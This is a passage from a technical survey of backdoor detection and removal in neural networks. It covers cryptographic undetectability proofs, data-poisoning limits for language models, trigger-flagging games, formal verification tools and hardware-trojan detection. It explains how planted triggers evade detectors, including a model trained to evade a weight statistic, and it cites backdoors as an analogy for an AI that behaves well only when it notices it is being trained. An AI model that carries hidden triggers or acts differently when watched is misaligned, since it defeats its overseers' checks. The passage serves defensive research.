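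Exhaustive search also requires a way to recognise a wrong answer, such as a copy of the original model to compare with. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a further complication for deep networks whose weights are public. In cryptography, "statistically" undetectable means that even unlimited computing power would not reliably distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. An exhaustive search could still find inputs where a small change flips the answer, but clean models would have such inputs about as often, so finding them would not show that anyone had planted a backdoor.

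### What counts as a clean model

Every undetectability theorem compares a backdoored model with a clean one. For random Fourier features, the clean model is easy to specify because training without a backdoor draws the first layer's weights from a known distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a deep network's weights after ordinary training, so later papers use other baselines.

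*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general and to language models, provided the developer obfuscates every model before releasing it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proved a white-box result for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

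| Result | Models covered | Tester's access | Main assumption | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Black-box | One-way functions | Honest training |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features | White-box | Hard lattice problems | Honest training |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One layer of random ReLU units | White-box | Sparse PCA | Honest training |
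| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | An obfuscated model |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | White-box | Sparse PCA | A copy with noise added to its weights |

Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. It is still too slow for practical use, and a client who expected an ordinary network would notice an obfuscated one. In the result for image classifiers, anyone with the original pre-trained weights could see that the delivered weights had changed, whether or not they contained a backdoor. The backdoored classifiers in the experiments were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

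Neither result compares a backdoored deep network with one trained normally. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) comes closer, but its claim of undetectability for modern networks is a conjecture. According to the paper, a full proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights, which is an open problem.

### Who must control the training

All of these results assume an attacker who controls the weights or part of the training process. For random Fourier features, controlling the random numbers is enough, so the company could run the client's chosen algorithm on the client's own data and still plant the backdoor. A client who demands proof of honest training must therefore also check the source of the randomness, for example by supplying it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works when the client is only renting computing power, but is much harder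 when the client also relies on the company's expertise.

Further training by the client may not help either. The same paper proves that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights.

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less control. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on such attacks when the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the examples. If training on *m* labelled examples teaches a model the rule, a defender with *m* labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it.

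To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers, using two kinds of secret rule. One rule depended on a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' backdoored models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93%. The other rule depended on all 16 positions and resembled a problem used in cryptography. Both the attackers' and the defenders' models stayed at about 50% on new sequences, even though the attackers' models reached 82 to 87% on their training examples.

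The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, so it gives little help to someone who has never seen it. Kaneko also tried getting examples from a trigger inversion tool, which searches the backdoored model for likely triggers. For triggers made of one or two required strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When the trigger had ten required strings, most runs missed the target accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

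Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule, and detecting that a backdoor exists can be easier. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested 14 ordinary backdoors, and a statistic computed from the weights alone ranked an exact trigger token first in all of them. The TrojAI contests also used no cryptographic trojans. But an attacker who knew the paper's statistic was able to train the model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. An ordinary backdoor can therefore escape a particular test without cryptography, although this is much weaker than escaping every efficient test.

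The theorems do not directly cover triggers that nobody planted. If honest training produces a trigger, the clean reference also contains it, so the tester has no difference to detect. Accidental triggers could still be hard to find for other reasons. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it notices signs of training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic construction like theirs, but find it much more plausible that it produces networks that are hard to read in a looser sense.

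### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

Because a backdoor can be undetectable in advance, Christiano and colleagues ask the defender only to flag the trigger when someone uses it. They describe this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class, such as decision trees of a certain size.
2. A referee draws the trigger *x*\* at random from that distribution.
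3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of random inputs.
4. The referee gives the defender either *f* and a random input or *f*\* and the trigger, with equal probability. The defender must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The random trigger prevents the attacker from swapping the roles of the two functions. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original that returns yes on the trigger, then move that yes to a random place. Whether given the original or the altered function, the defender would see one yes in a random place and a random input, and could only guess.

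How well the defender can do depends on the class's **VC dimension**, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A larger VC dimension means a more flexible class. For example, rules of the form "answer yes if the number is above *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either way but can't label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no.

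With unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest possible chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension multiplied by ε, capped at 50% because the defender can always guess. The defender can achieve this by drawing random inputs, labelling them with the suspect function and using them to predict the function's output on the input in question. If the prediction differs from the actual output, the defender suspects a trigger. The defender can make the result more reliable by repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ, but large enough to give good predictions.

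For the 20-bit trigger, ε is 2⁻²⁰, and the proof suggests samples of about 210,000 inputs. If the class had a VC dimension of 100, the defender would lose only about 0.14% of the time, given enough votes. A rarer trigger would make this defence stronger, because the attacker could change less of the function and would have to choose a stranger one. Sampling in the hope of hitting the trigger, by contrast, works less well as the trigger gets rarer. However, the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so for a network with billions of parameters the guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that appears once in a million inputs.

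The general prediction method also takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, and for some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn.

Decision trees are especially easy to defend when inputs are uniformly random. The defender runs the input through the tree and flags it if it ends at an unusually deep leaf. An input that carries the 20-bit trigger ends at least 20 steps down, because the tree must check all 20 secret bits. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a thousand goes that deep. The check requires only one run of the tree and no other data.

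Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its output. The defence doesn't carry over easily to other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a pair of logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input, the trigger, even though every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender who looked for rare activity at individual gates would find nothing unusual on the trigger, but rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the rare part.

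If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, then in the game with polynomial-size logical circuits, some attacker can prevent every efficient defender from doing noticeably better than guessing, even when the defender is shown the trigger. The same limit applies to neural networks in the worst case, because they can reproduce any such circuit. The proof assumes that the defender has only the finished function. A defender who also had the secret key used to build it could easily detect the trigger.

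### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) do not try to detect triggers. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it to add the results. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

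For machine learning, their aim is to replace the suspect model with one that is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. This requires two conditions:

- **The suspect model is accurate on average.** The client can check this with a modest number of labelled examples.
- **The correct answers follow a simple enough pattern, and the distribution of inputs is known.** In general, the client has to assume this.

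The proofs cover cases where inputs are uniformly distributed and the correct answer is close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function of bits. A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parities in which no non-zero weight is small. A parity records whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

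The 20-bit classifier shows how removal works in the Fourier-heavy case. As before, *g* returns the first bit. When the backdoored classifier is written as a sum of parities, the first bit has a weight of almost 1, and the trigger's effect is spread over about a million other parities, each with a weight of only 2⁻¹⁹. These weights are tiny because each is an average over all inputs, and averaging also hid the trigger from importance scores. The method keeps only the parities with large weights and re-estimates their weights from clean data, so it recovers *g* without the trigger.

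For linear functions, the method corrects one output at a time. It picks two random points on a line through the input in question, queries the suspect model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the correct output for that input. Each point on its own has the same distribution as an ordinary random input, so the model's outputs at both are probably correct. The method repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. It needs only black-box access and no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features.

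Extending the line magnifies small errors, which makes the corrected answer less accurate. With 1,000 features, the basic guarantee requires the suspect model's error on most inputs to be 20,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the corrected answer. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy when the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

An earlier defence in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper averages the model's outputs over inputs close to the given one. This prevents small changes to an input from having a large effect, but an attacker can get around it with larger changes or by corrupting the answers for all the nearby inputs. The 2024 method draws its points from the full input distribution, and an attacker can't corrupt many of those without lowering the model's measured accuracy.

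It also protects against an attacker who chooses the exact input, which attackers can't do in the runtime game of Christiano and colleagues. But it assumes the attacker has no control over the distribution of inputs or the correct answers. Nobody has shown that the correct answers in tasks such as writing code or answering questions fit any of the simple patterns in the proofs.

Removal also can't distinguish a planted exception from a genuine one. If the correct answer changed whenever the 20 bits matched *s*, the method would still return *g*, and the user would lose a rule that mattered only in rare situations.

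## Formal verification of particular neural networks

Deciding whether a network depends on a feature is hard in the worst case, but verification tools can answer many such questions about particular networks within minutes. Their methods also show why proving a network has no backdoor is harder than proving it is robust on a single image.

### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property the outputs should have for every input in the set. For example, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness level per pixel, and the property might be that the label stays the same. The verifier looks for either a proof that the property holds or a witness that it doesn't, which verification researchers call a counterexample.

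Most tools calculate what each unit of the network can output over the whole set at once, layer by layer. In the simplest method, interval bound propagation, the tool keeps a minimum and a maximum for each unit. Consider a single ReLU unit, which passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise:

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₂₀ − 19), with every *x* between 0 and 1.

The sum lies between 0 and 20, so the value inside the brackets lies between −19 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 1. Calculating these bounds takes about 20 additions and shows that the unit may be able to fire. Setting every *x* to 1 confirms that it can. Random binary inputs make the unit fire only once in 1,048,576 draws on average, because all 20 bits must be 1. If each *x* is a random number between 0 and 1, the unit fires about once in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ draws.

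The same method can raise a false alarm. If *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1 and the earlier layers always make them equal, then ReLU(*a* − *b*) is always 0. But the method uses a separate interval for each value and ignores the link between them, so it bounds *a* − *b* between −1 and 1 and allows an output of up to 1.

More detailed bounds track such links. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) contrasts intervals with zonotopes, which write each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. If *a* and *b* are both ½ + ½ε, with the same ε, their difference is zero. DeepPoly, a widely used alternative, bounds each unit from above and below by linear expressions in the units of the previous layer. Substituting these expressions back towards the input lets common terms cancel.

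DeepPoly still loses precision at any ReLU whose input could be either negative or positive. If that input *z* ranges from *l* to *u*, the ReLU's graph bends at zero, and DeepPoly bounds it with two straight lines. The upper line, *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), touches the graph only at the two ends. These small errors build up in a deep network.

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Suppose it must prove that ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1. Interval bounds allow each term to reach 1, so they only show that the total is at most 2. But the second term is zero when *x* ≥ 0, and the first is zero when *x* ≤ 0, so the total is at most 1 in both cases. DeepPoly's bounds would prove this example without a split, but larger networks often need both techniques.

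Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, the bounds often show that a unit is always on or always off, and the tool drops a case once the bounds for that case prove the property. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

Two terms describe what a verifier's answers are worth:

- **Sound:** every property that the verifier reports as proved really holds.
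- **Complete:** given enough time, the verifier settles every question with a proof or a counterexample.

Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as the false alarm shows. Splitting on every undecided ReLU makes the method complete, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and an exact answer is easy to compute. Sampling can find real counterexamples, but a tool that reported a proof because sampling found none would be unsound.

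### Stating that a network has no backdoor

A robustness property concerns one image at a time and is too strict to test for backdoors. Changing a few pixels is often enough to fool a network on one image, even if nobody has tampered with the network. A backdoor trigger is a single pattern that works on most images. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) therefore try to prove that no single trigger of a given size, at any position, makes the network assign the target label to at least a fraction θ of images. The threshold θ allows for triggers that sometimes fail.

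*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies the simpler question of whether some trigger sends every image to the target label. For ReLU networks whose trigger pixels take values from a finite list, this question is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class that also contains feature relevance for neural networks. Checking robustness is one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which theorists think unlikely, no method can always settle the trigger question with a polynomial number of robustness checks. Practical tools search over candidate triggers and check each one, and Wurm's result implies that no tool can avoid that outer search.

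Wurm also shows how a search can find a trigger that does not exist. In one constructed network, the candidate trigger is a single pixel that may only be 0 or 1, and neither value sends the input to the target label. A search that treats the pixel as continuous can set it to ½, which does. Many trigger inversion tools use gradients and therefore search continuous values. Wurm suggests this may be one reason they reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

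### Proving the absence of small patches

Pham and Sun's method combines a proof about all triggers with a random sample of images. They tested it on networks that classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, and looked for triggers of 3 by 3 pixels. For each target label, the tool works as follows:

1. Draw *K* test images at random.
2. Choose one of the 676 possible positions for the trigger. Let its nine pixels take any value in the allowed range, and keep the rest of each image fixed.
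3. Use DeepPoly to derive, for each image, linear constraints that a trigger must satisfy to produce the target label.
4. Combine the constraints from all *K* images, because the same trigger has to fool every one of them. If they contradict each other, no trigger works at this position.
5. If the constraints have a solution, try it on the real images, since loose bounds may have allowed a false trigger. If it fails, search for a working trigger by optimisation.
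6. After checking every position, record whether the set is safe, then draw a new set.

The tool can rule out a position once it finds one image that the network won't assign the target label with any trigger at that position, so it often doesn't need to check the other images.

Nine pixels with 256 brightness levels each allow about 4.7 × 10²¹ patterns at each position. That is too many to test one by one, but the linear constraints cover them all.

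But the images are a sample, so the last step is statistical. If a trigger fools a share θ of all images, it fools all *K* images in a random set with probability about θᴷ. With θ = 0.9 and *K* = 5, this is 59%, so if such a trigger existed, at most 41% of random sets could be safe. If clearly more than 41% of the tested sets are safe, that is evidence that no such trigger exists.

The tool uses a sequential hypothesis test to determine when to stop. After each set, it updates a likelihood ratio comparing how well the results fit safe rates of 40% and 42%. It accepts that the network has no such trigger once the ratio falls below about 0.01. Pham and Sun set both of the test's error rates at 1%.

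For a small network with three hidden layers of ten units, label 0 took 95 rounds. Each safe set lowers the ratio by just under 5%, so 95 rounds is the fewest possible with these settings, and all 95 sets must have been safe. Label 2 took 188 rounds. By the same arithmetic, about 133 of its sets were safe, or 71%, still well above 41%.

So this "verification" of label 0 is based on 475 draws from a collection of 10,000 test images. It has a stated error rate and applies only to images like those in the collection. Combining proof with sampling suits rare triggers well, because the proof covers the trigger and sampling covers only the ordinary images on which the trigger would work.

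Unreliable triggers are harder to rule out. The chair that set off a TrojAI classifier on 17.6% of images would do so on all five images in a random set only about 0.02% of the time. To rule it out with *K* = 5, the tool would have to show that more than 99.98% of sets are safe, which would take over 13,000 rounds even if every set passed.

### Results on clean and backdoored networks

Pham and Sun first ran only the proof step, using the first 100 test images. They tested all ten target labels on each of 51 networks trained on clean data. In 455 of the 510 cases, or 89%, the tool proved that no 3 by 3 trigger could work on all 100 images. In the other cases, either a trigger existed that the tool didn't find or the bounds were too loose.

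Most of these networks had only 10 to 50 units per layer, but the proofs also succeeded for every label on six larger ones. Three of those were convolutional, and another had 1,024 units per layer, for which the proofs took about four hours.

The full statistical test is much slower because it may repeat the proof step hundreds of times, so the researchers ran it on only six of the small networks. With θ = 0.9 and *K* = 5, three networks passed for all ten labels and a fourth passed for nine. Lowering θ to 0.8 made the test harder to pass, and many runs reached their time limit of two or ten hours.

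For one of the six networks, the tool found working triggers for two labels at θ = 0.8, although the network had been trained only on clean data. Pham and Sun suggest that these may be universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many inputs without anyone having planted them. A proof about a network's behaviour covers accidental triggers as well as planted ones, so a trigger found this way is not evidence of tampering.

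The researchers also trained 45 networks on data in which 20% of the images carried a white square and a false label. The tool recovered the exact square from 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average. In the other 12, the backdoor itself had failed, either because it worked on fewer than 80% of images or because the network gave every image the target label. The experiment was easier than a blind search because the researchers gave the tool the trigger's size and only images on which the planted square worked.

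### Other certificates against backdoors

Some methods protect individual predictions instead of examining a finished network. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, in which a system adds random noise to the data many times and returns the most common answer. A small change to the data barely alters the distribution of noisy versions, so it can't overturn an answer that has a large enough lead.

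The resulting guarantees were weak. According to Pham and Sun, they covered only two-pixel triggers on a two-layer network with two labels, with every input rounded to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness against backdoors.

*PECAN* (2023) trains several networks on separate parts of the data instead of using random noise. A poisoned example can then affect only the network trained on the part that contains it. An existing verification method certifies that small changes to an input can't alter a network's answer. If enough unpoisoned networks agree and have these certificates, neither the poisoned data nor a small trigger can change the overall result. In tests on images and malware, PECAN reduced the success of real backdoor attacks by an order of magnitude compared with a range of other defences. But it requires control over training,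 so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

Other work does apply to finished networks, and looks for a single change that fools the network on many inputs. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) combined linear bounds with integer programming, a form of exact search. Their method uses the fact that all inputs share the same change, so it gives tighter results than separate proofs for each input. Like Pham and Sun, they also combined proof with sampling, using a random batch to calculate error bounds for a whole population of inputs. They used the certificates to identify the target labels of backdoors as well.

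*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) states a similar property for *k* inputs, namely that no single change of at most ε per feature makes the network misclassify all of them. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) extends the idea to a distribution and considers the highest probability with which any one small change alters the network's answer. With a small ε, such a property covers a faint pattern spread over the whole image, but not a bright white square that changes only nine pixels by a large amount.

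### The size of network that current tools can handle

The annual verification competition gives the broadest picture of what these tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 questions in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

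The results for individual benchmarks varied more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules for the advice given to pilots | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 160 of 200 |
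| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after very small changes to pixels | 123 of 200 |
| SoundnessBench | Up to 1.7 million | Artificial properties, some with hidden counterexamples | 59 of 60 |

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that simple methods could settle, so all 123 proofs come from relatively hard cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes easy proofs too.

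SoundnessBench is the closest of these tests to a search for a rare trigger, because its designers hid some counterexamples from the usual gradient-based searches. SuperSimple, a baseline that follows gradients and then tries linear bounds without splitting, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. For the sentence classifiers, SuperSimple found 662 counterexamples, as many as the winner, while SobolBox, a black-box tool that samples inputs and then improves the most promising ones, found only 203. So gradients were enough when the counterexamples were easy to reach, but finding the hidden ones required a more systematic search.

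Another benchmark turned random logical formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the proofs of worst-case hardness do. Four tools solved all 100 problems. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the random examples were not hard enough to reach the worst case.

### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 answers from eight tools that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of them, and its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one, on SoundnessBench.

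These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, and they probably omit some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, compared with the winner's 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. On a different benchmark, other tools found valid counterexamples to eight properties, and ACT lost points on seven of them. ACT's transformer results are therefore weak evidence that the tool is sound.

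Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on how the software runs the network. In 2026 the organisers specified a single software version and began rejecting inputs even slightly outside the stated set.

Advocates of verification want tools to supply proofs that others can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature verifier directly would be nearly infeasible, because it is a large and complex program. Checking one of its proofs is much simpler. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers that combine them into an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. A small program can check those multipliers, so users don't have to trust the tool that found them. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*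 (2025) does this check with exact fractions, which avoids rounding. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### The specification problem

Even a perfectly checked proof covers only the triggers and behaviours in its specification. Pham and Sun's results cover square patches of 3 by 3 pixels. They explain that a larger square can cover a trigger of unknown shape, although the bounds may then become too loose to prove anything. They could also handle a trigger blended into the image if they knew the blending proportion. A trigger disguised as a natural reflection is much harder, because the specification would have to define where the reflection falls in each image. For the chair in TrojAI, the specification would need a formula for every way a chair can appear in a photograph.

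Asking whether the output depends on certain features at all avoids the need to describe the trigger. Wurm shows that existing tools for comparing networks could answer this by checking whether two copies of the network always agree when their inputs differ only in the suspect features. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, was designed partly to express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one.

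However, Wurm considers exact independence the wrong specification for a trained model. If a feature is correlated with anything useful in the training data, the network will probably respond to it at least slightly, so the check will fail even when the effect is too small to matter. In the 20-bit classifier, the bits that *g* and the trigger don't use have exactly zero effect, but training rarely produces exact zeros. A more useful specification would limit how much the output may depend on a feature, and Wurm places the problem of checking such a limit one level higher in the complexity hierarchy.

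### What this leaves for language models

Language models are far larger than the networks in the competition. Even the 270-million-parameter model from Bullwinkel's experiments is over 3,500 times as large as the competition's vision transformers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) covers some of the certificates that researchers have developed for recurrent networks and transformers that process text. But *BlockCert* (2025) still describes tools such as α,β-CROWN as giving guarantees for "moderately sized models".

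BlockCert replaces a block of a transformer with an explicit approximation and issues a certificate of how closely the two agree on a chosen data set. Anyone can recheck the certificate automatically. But if no text in the data set contains a backdoor's trigger, the approximation could leave out the backdoor and still agree closely with the original.

Text also makes the input set awkward to describe. Even a five-token trigger has far too many possible forms to check one by one. A verifier could instead use a box that encloses the numerical vectors representing the tokens, but the box would also contain points that correspond to no token. A proof over the whole box would still be valid, but a violation might occur only at points that no real text can produce.

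In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that reads the vector. The designers reworded sentences from two data sets, one of medical questions and one of users asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, they found the smallest box containing its vector and those of its rewordings. The winning tool proved 418 boxes safe and found violations in the other 662. But a violating point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rewording that the designers didn't think of may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model, which could have a backdoor of its own.

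Outputs raise a similar difficulty. For insecure code, a specification could require that CodeQL find no flaw in anything the model writes. The verifier would then have to analyse both the scanner and the model, over answers that may be hundreds of tokens long. The verifier would also miss any flaw that CodeQL can't recognise.

Advocates reply that tests cannot provide the same kind of guarantee. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes neural network verification as the only technique it covers that can determine whether any input in a declared set changes a component's output. The designers of safeNLP propose using small verified models as filters for larger language systems. Such a filter could reliably block a known trigger, but only if someone had included that trigger in its specification.

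Verification also has a wider range of applications than it did a few years ago. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most earlier work dealt with small changes to images. The 2026 competition also included networks for power grids, databases, malware detection and aircraft maintenance. One benchmark required properties to hold over a control system's entire range of states, and the winner settled all 12 cases. Those systems have two to six inputs, and engineers can specify exactly which states are unsafe.

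## Evidence from hardware and software testing

Chip designers and programmers faced the problem of rare triggers before machine learning researchers did. Part of a chip design bought from a supplier may contain an extra circuit that leaks a secret key when a certain input pattern arrives. A program may crash on only one input in four billion. Testers can read the exact logic of these systems, as gates or lines of code, so their experiments show how well each method works under favourable conditions.

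### Looking for low influence inside a chip

A digital chip consists of gates, which compute functions such as AND and OR, and wires, which carry a 0 or a 1 between gates. In 2013 Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan published FANCI, a tool that looks for wires that almost never affect the wires they feed. It relies on the idea that a malicious circuit will probably be idle most of the time, because a supplier's design must behave nearly as ordered to pass the buyer's tests.

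FANCI measures the **control value** of an input wire on an output wire. This is the share of all possible combinations of 0s and 1s on the wires feeding the output for which flipping the input flips the output. It is the input's influence, calculated for one small piece of the chip with every combination equally likely.

In a 20-input AND gate, flipping one input changes the output only if the other 19 are all 1, so each input has a control value of 2⁻¹⁹, compared with ½ in a two-input AND gate. The 20 inputs would still have tiny control values if the large gate were built from many small ones, because FANCI traces each wire back through the gates that feed it.

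The secret bits of the 20-bit classifier have the same influence, which was too close to zero to serve as a warning. In a chip, however, the wiring shows which wires feed a gate, so near-zero influence from a connected wire is suspicious. FANCI doesn't need to measure the influence precisely. It checks a fixed number of rows instead of the whole table, and with 10,000 rows it would have a 98% chance of seeing no effect from a given input of the AND gate. A tester sampling the whole system would count that as a clean result, but FANCI flags the wire.

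FANCI also measures how close a wire comes to always having the same value. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a "ticking timebomb", a 40-bit counter that triggers a backdoor after 2⁴⁰ clock cycles. A chip running at a billion cycles a second would reach that count in 18 minutes, but a simulation running at 10,000 cycles a second would need about three and a half years. FANCI can flag the circuit that checks the counter without waiting for the count to finish.

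### A contest against FANCI

The same paper describes a 2013 contest in which research groups designed circuits with hidden backdoors, and the Columbia University team behind FANCI had about three days to find them. The groups knew they had to beat FANCI and could choose any digital design. They earned more points for backdoors that would also get past ordinary tests.

FANCI detected every backdoor that the organisers classed as stealthy, but only a few of the frequently active ones. One stealthy backdoor needed a 66-bit code to activate. Waksman and colleagues note that comparing only the circuit's inputs with its final outputs might have missed it, but checking every internal wire made the backdoor's 66-input AND gate easy to notice. The same attackers hid two other backdoors behind the reset signal and one half of the clock cycle. FANCI missed both because they were active too often to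 look unusual. Ordinary tests should catch such backdoors if testers remember to check the reset and clock signals.

In a third kind of design, one team split its logic into small steps and put a flip-flop, a one-bit memory, between them. FANCI did not easily detect this design because the tool mostly stopped its analysis at flip-flops and because the trigger fired often enough that its scores weren't especially low. Later trojan designs also evaded FANCI.

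FANCI also raises false alarms, because plenty of harmless logic is nearly unused. On a benchmark display controller with 70,162 gates, five of which belonged to a trojan, it flagged 706 gates, so at least 701 were false alarms. On a serial-port circuit with 311 gates, 13 of which belonged to a trojan, it flagged 37, so at least 24 were false alarms. An engineer would have to check these by hand, which took the defenders in the contest about an hour per design.

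### Tests that drive rare signals

FANCI reads a design without running it, which doesn't help if someone adds a trojan later, at the factory. Testers of finished chips can apply input patterns and compare the outputs with those of a trusted design. Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009), in *MERO*, choose patterns that drive rarely active signals to their unusual values again and again, on the assumption that an attacker will build a trigger from such signals. Their method has four steps:

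1. Simulate the trusted design on 100,000 random patterns, and list every signal that takes one of its two values at most 20% of the time.
2. Sort the patterns by how many of these signals each one sets to their rare values.
3. Flip the bits of each pattern one at a time, and keep a flip if it raises that number.
4. Stop once every signal on the list has taken its rare value 1,000 times.

The team tested the patterns on eight benchmark circuits with simulated trojans. Each trojan's trigger was a random combination of two or four rare signals. A trojan counted as detected only if it fired and changed an output that testers could see.

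| Average over eight circuits | Standard tests for manufacturing defects | 100,000 random patterns | MERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-signal trojans that fired | 74.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Two-signal trojans detected | 58.1% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| Four-signal trojans that fired | 19.7% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
| Four-signal trojans detected | 13.4% | 72.3% | 82.8% |

MERO used about 14,500 patterns on average, 85% fewer than the random set. Almost all of its average gain on four-signal trojans came from two circuits, where detection rose from 30% to 90% and from 38% to 68%. Detection fell on three other circuits, by up to eight percentage points.

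These triggers were also not very rare. Four independent signals that are each active 20% of the time coincide once in 625 patterns on average, and random testing had already set off 89% of the four-signal trojans. Chakraborty and colleagues show why longer triggers are harder to set off. If the signals are independent and each takes its rare value *N* times, the expected number of times they all coincide is roughly *N* multiplied by the probabilities of all the signals but one. With four signals at 20% each and *N* = 1,000, they would coincide about eight times.

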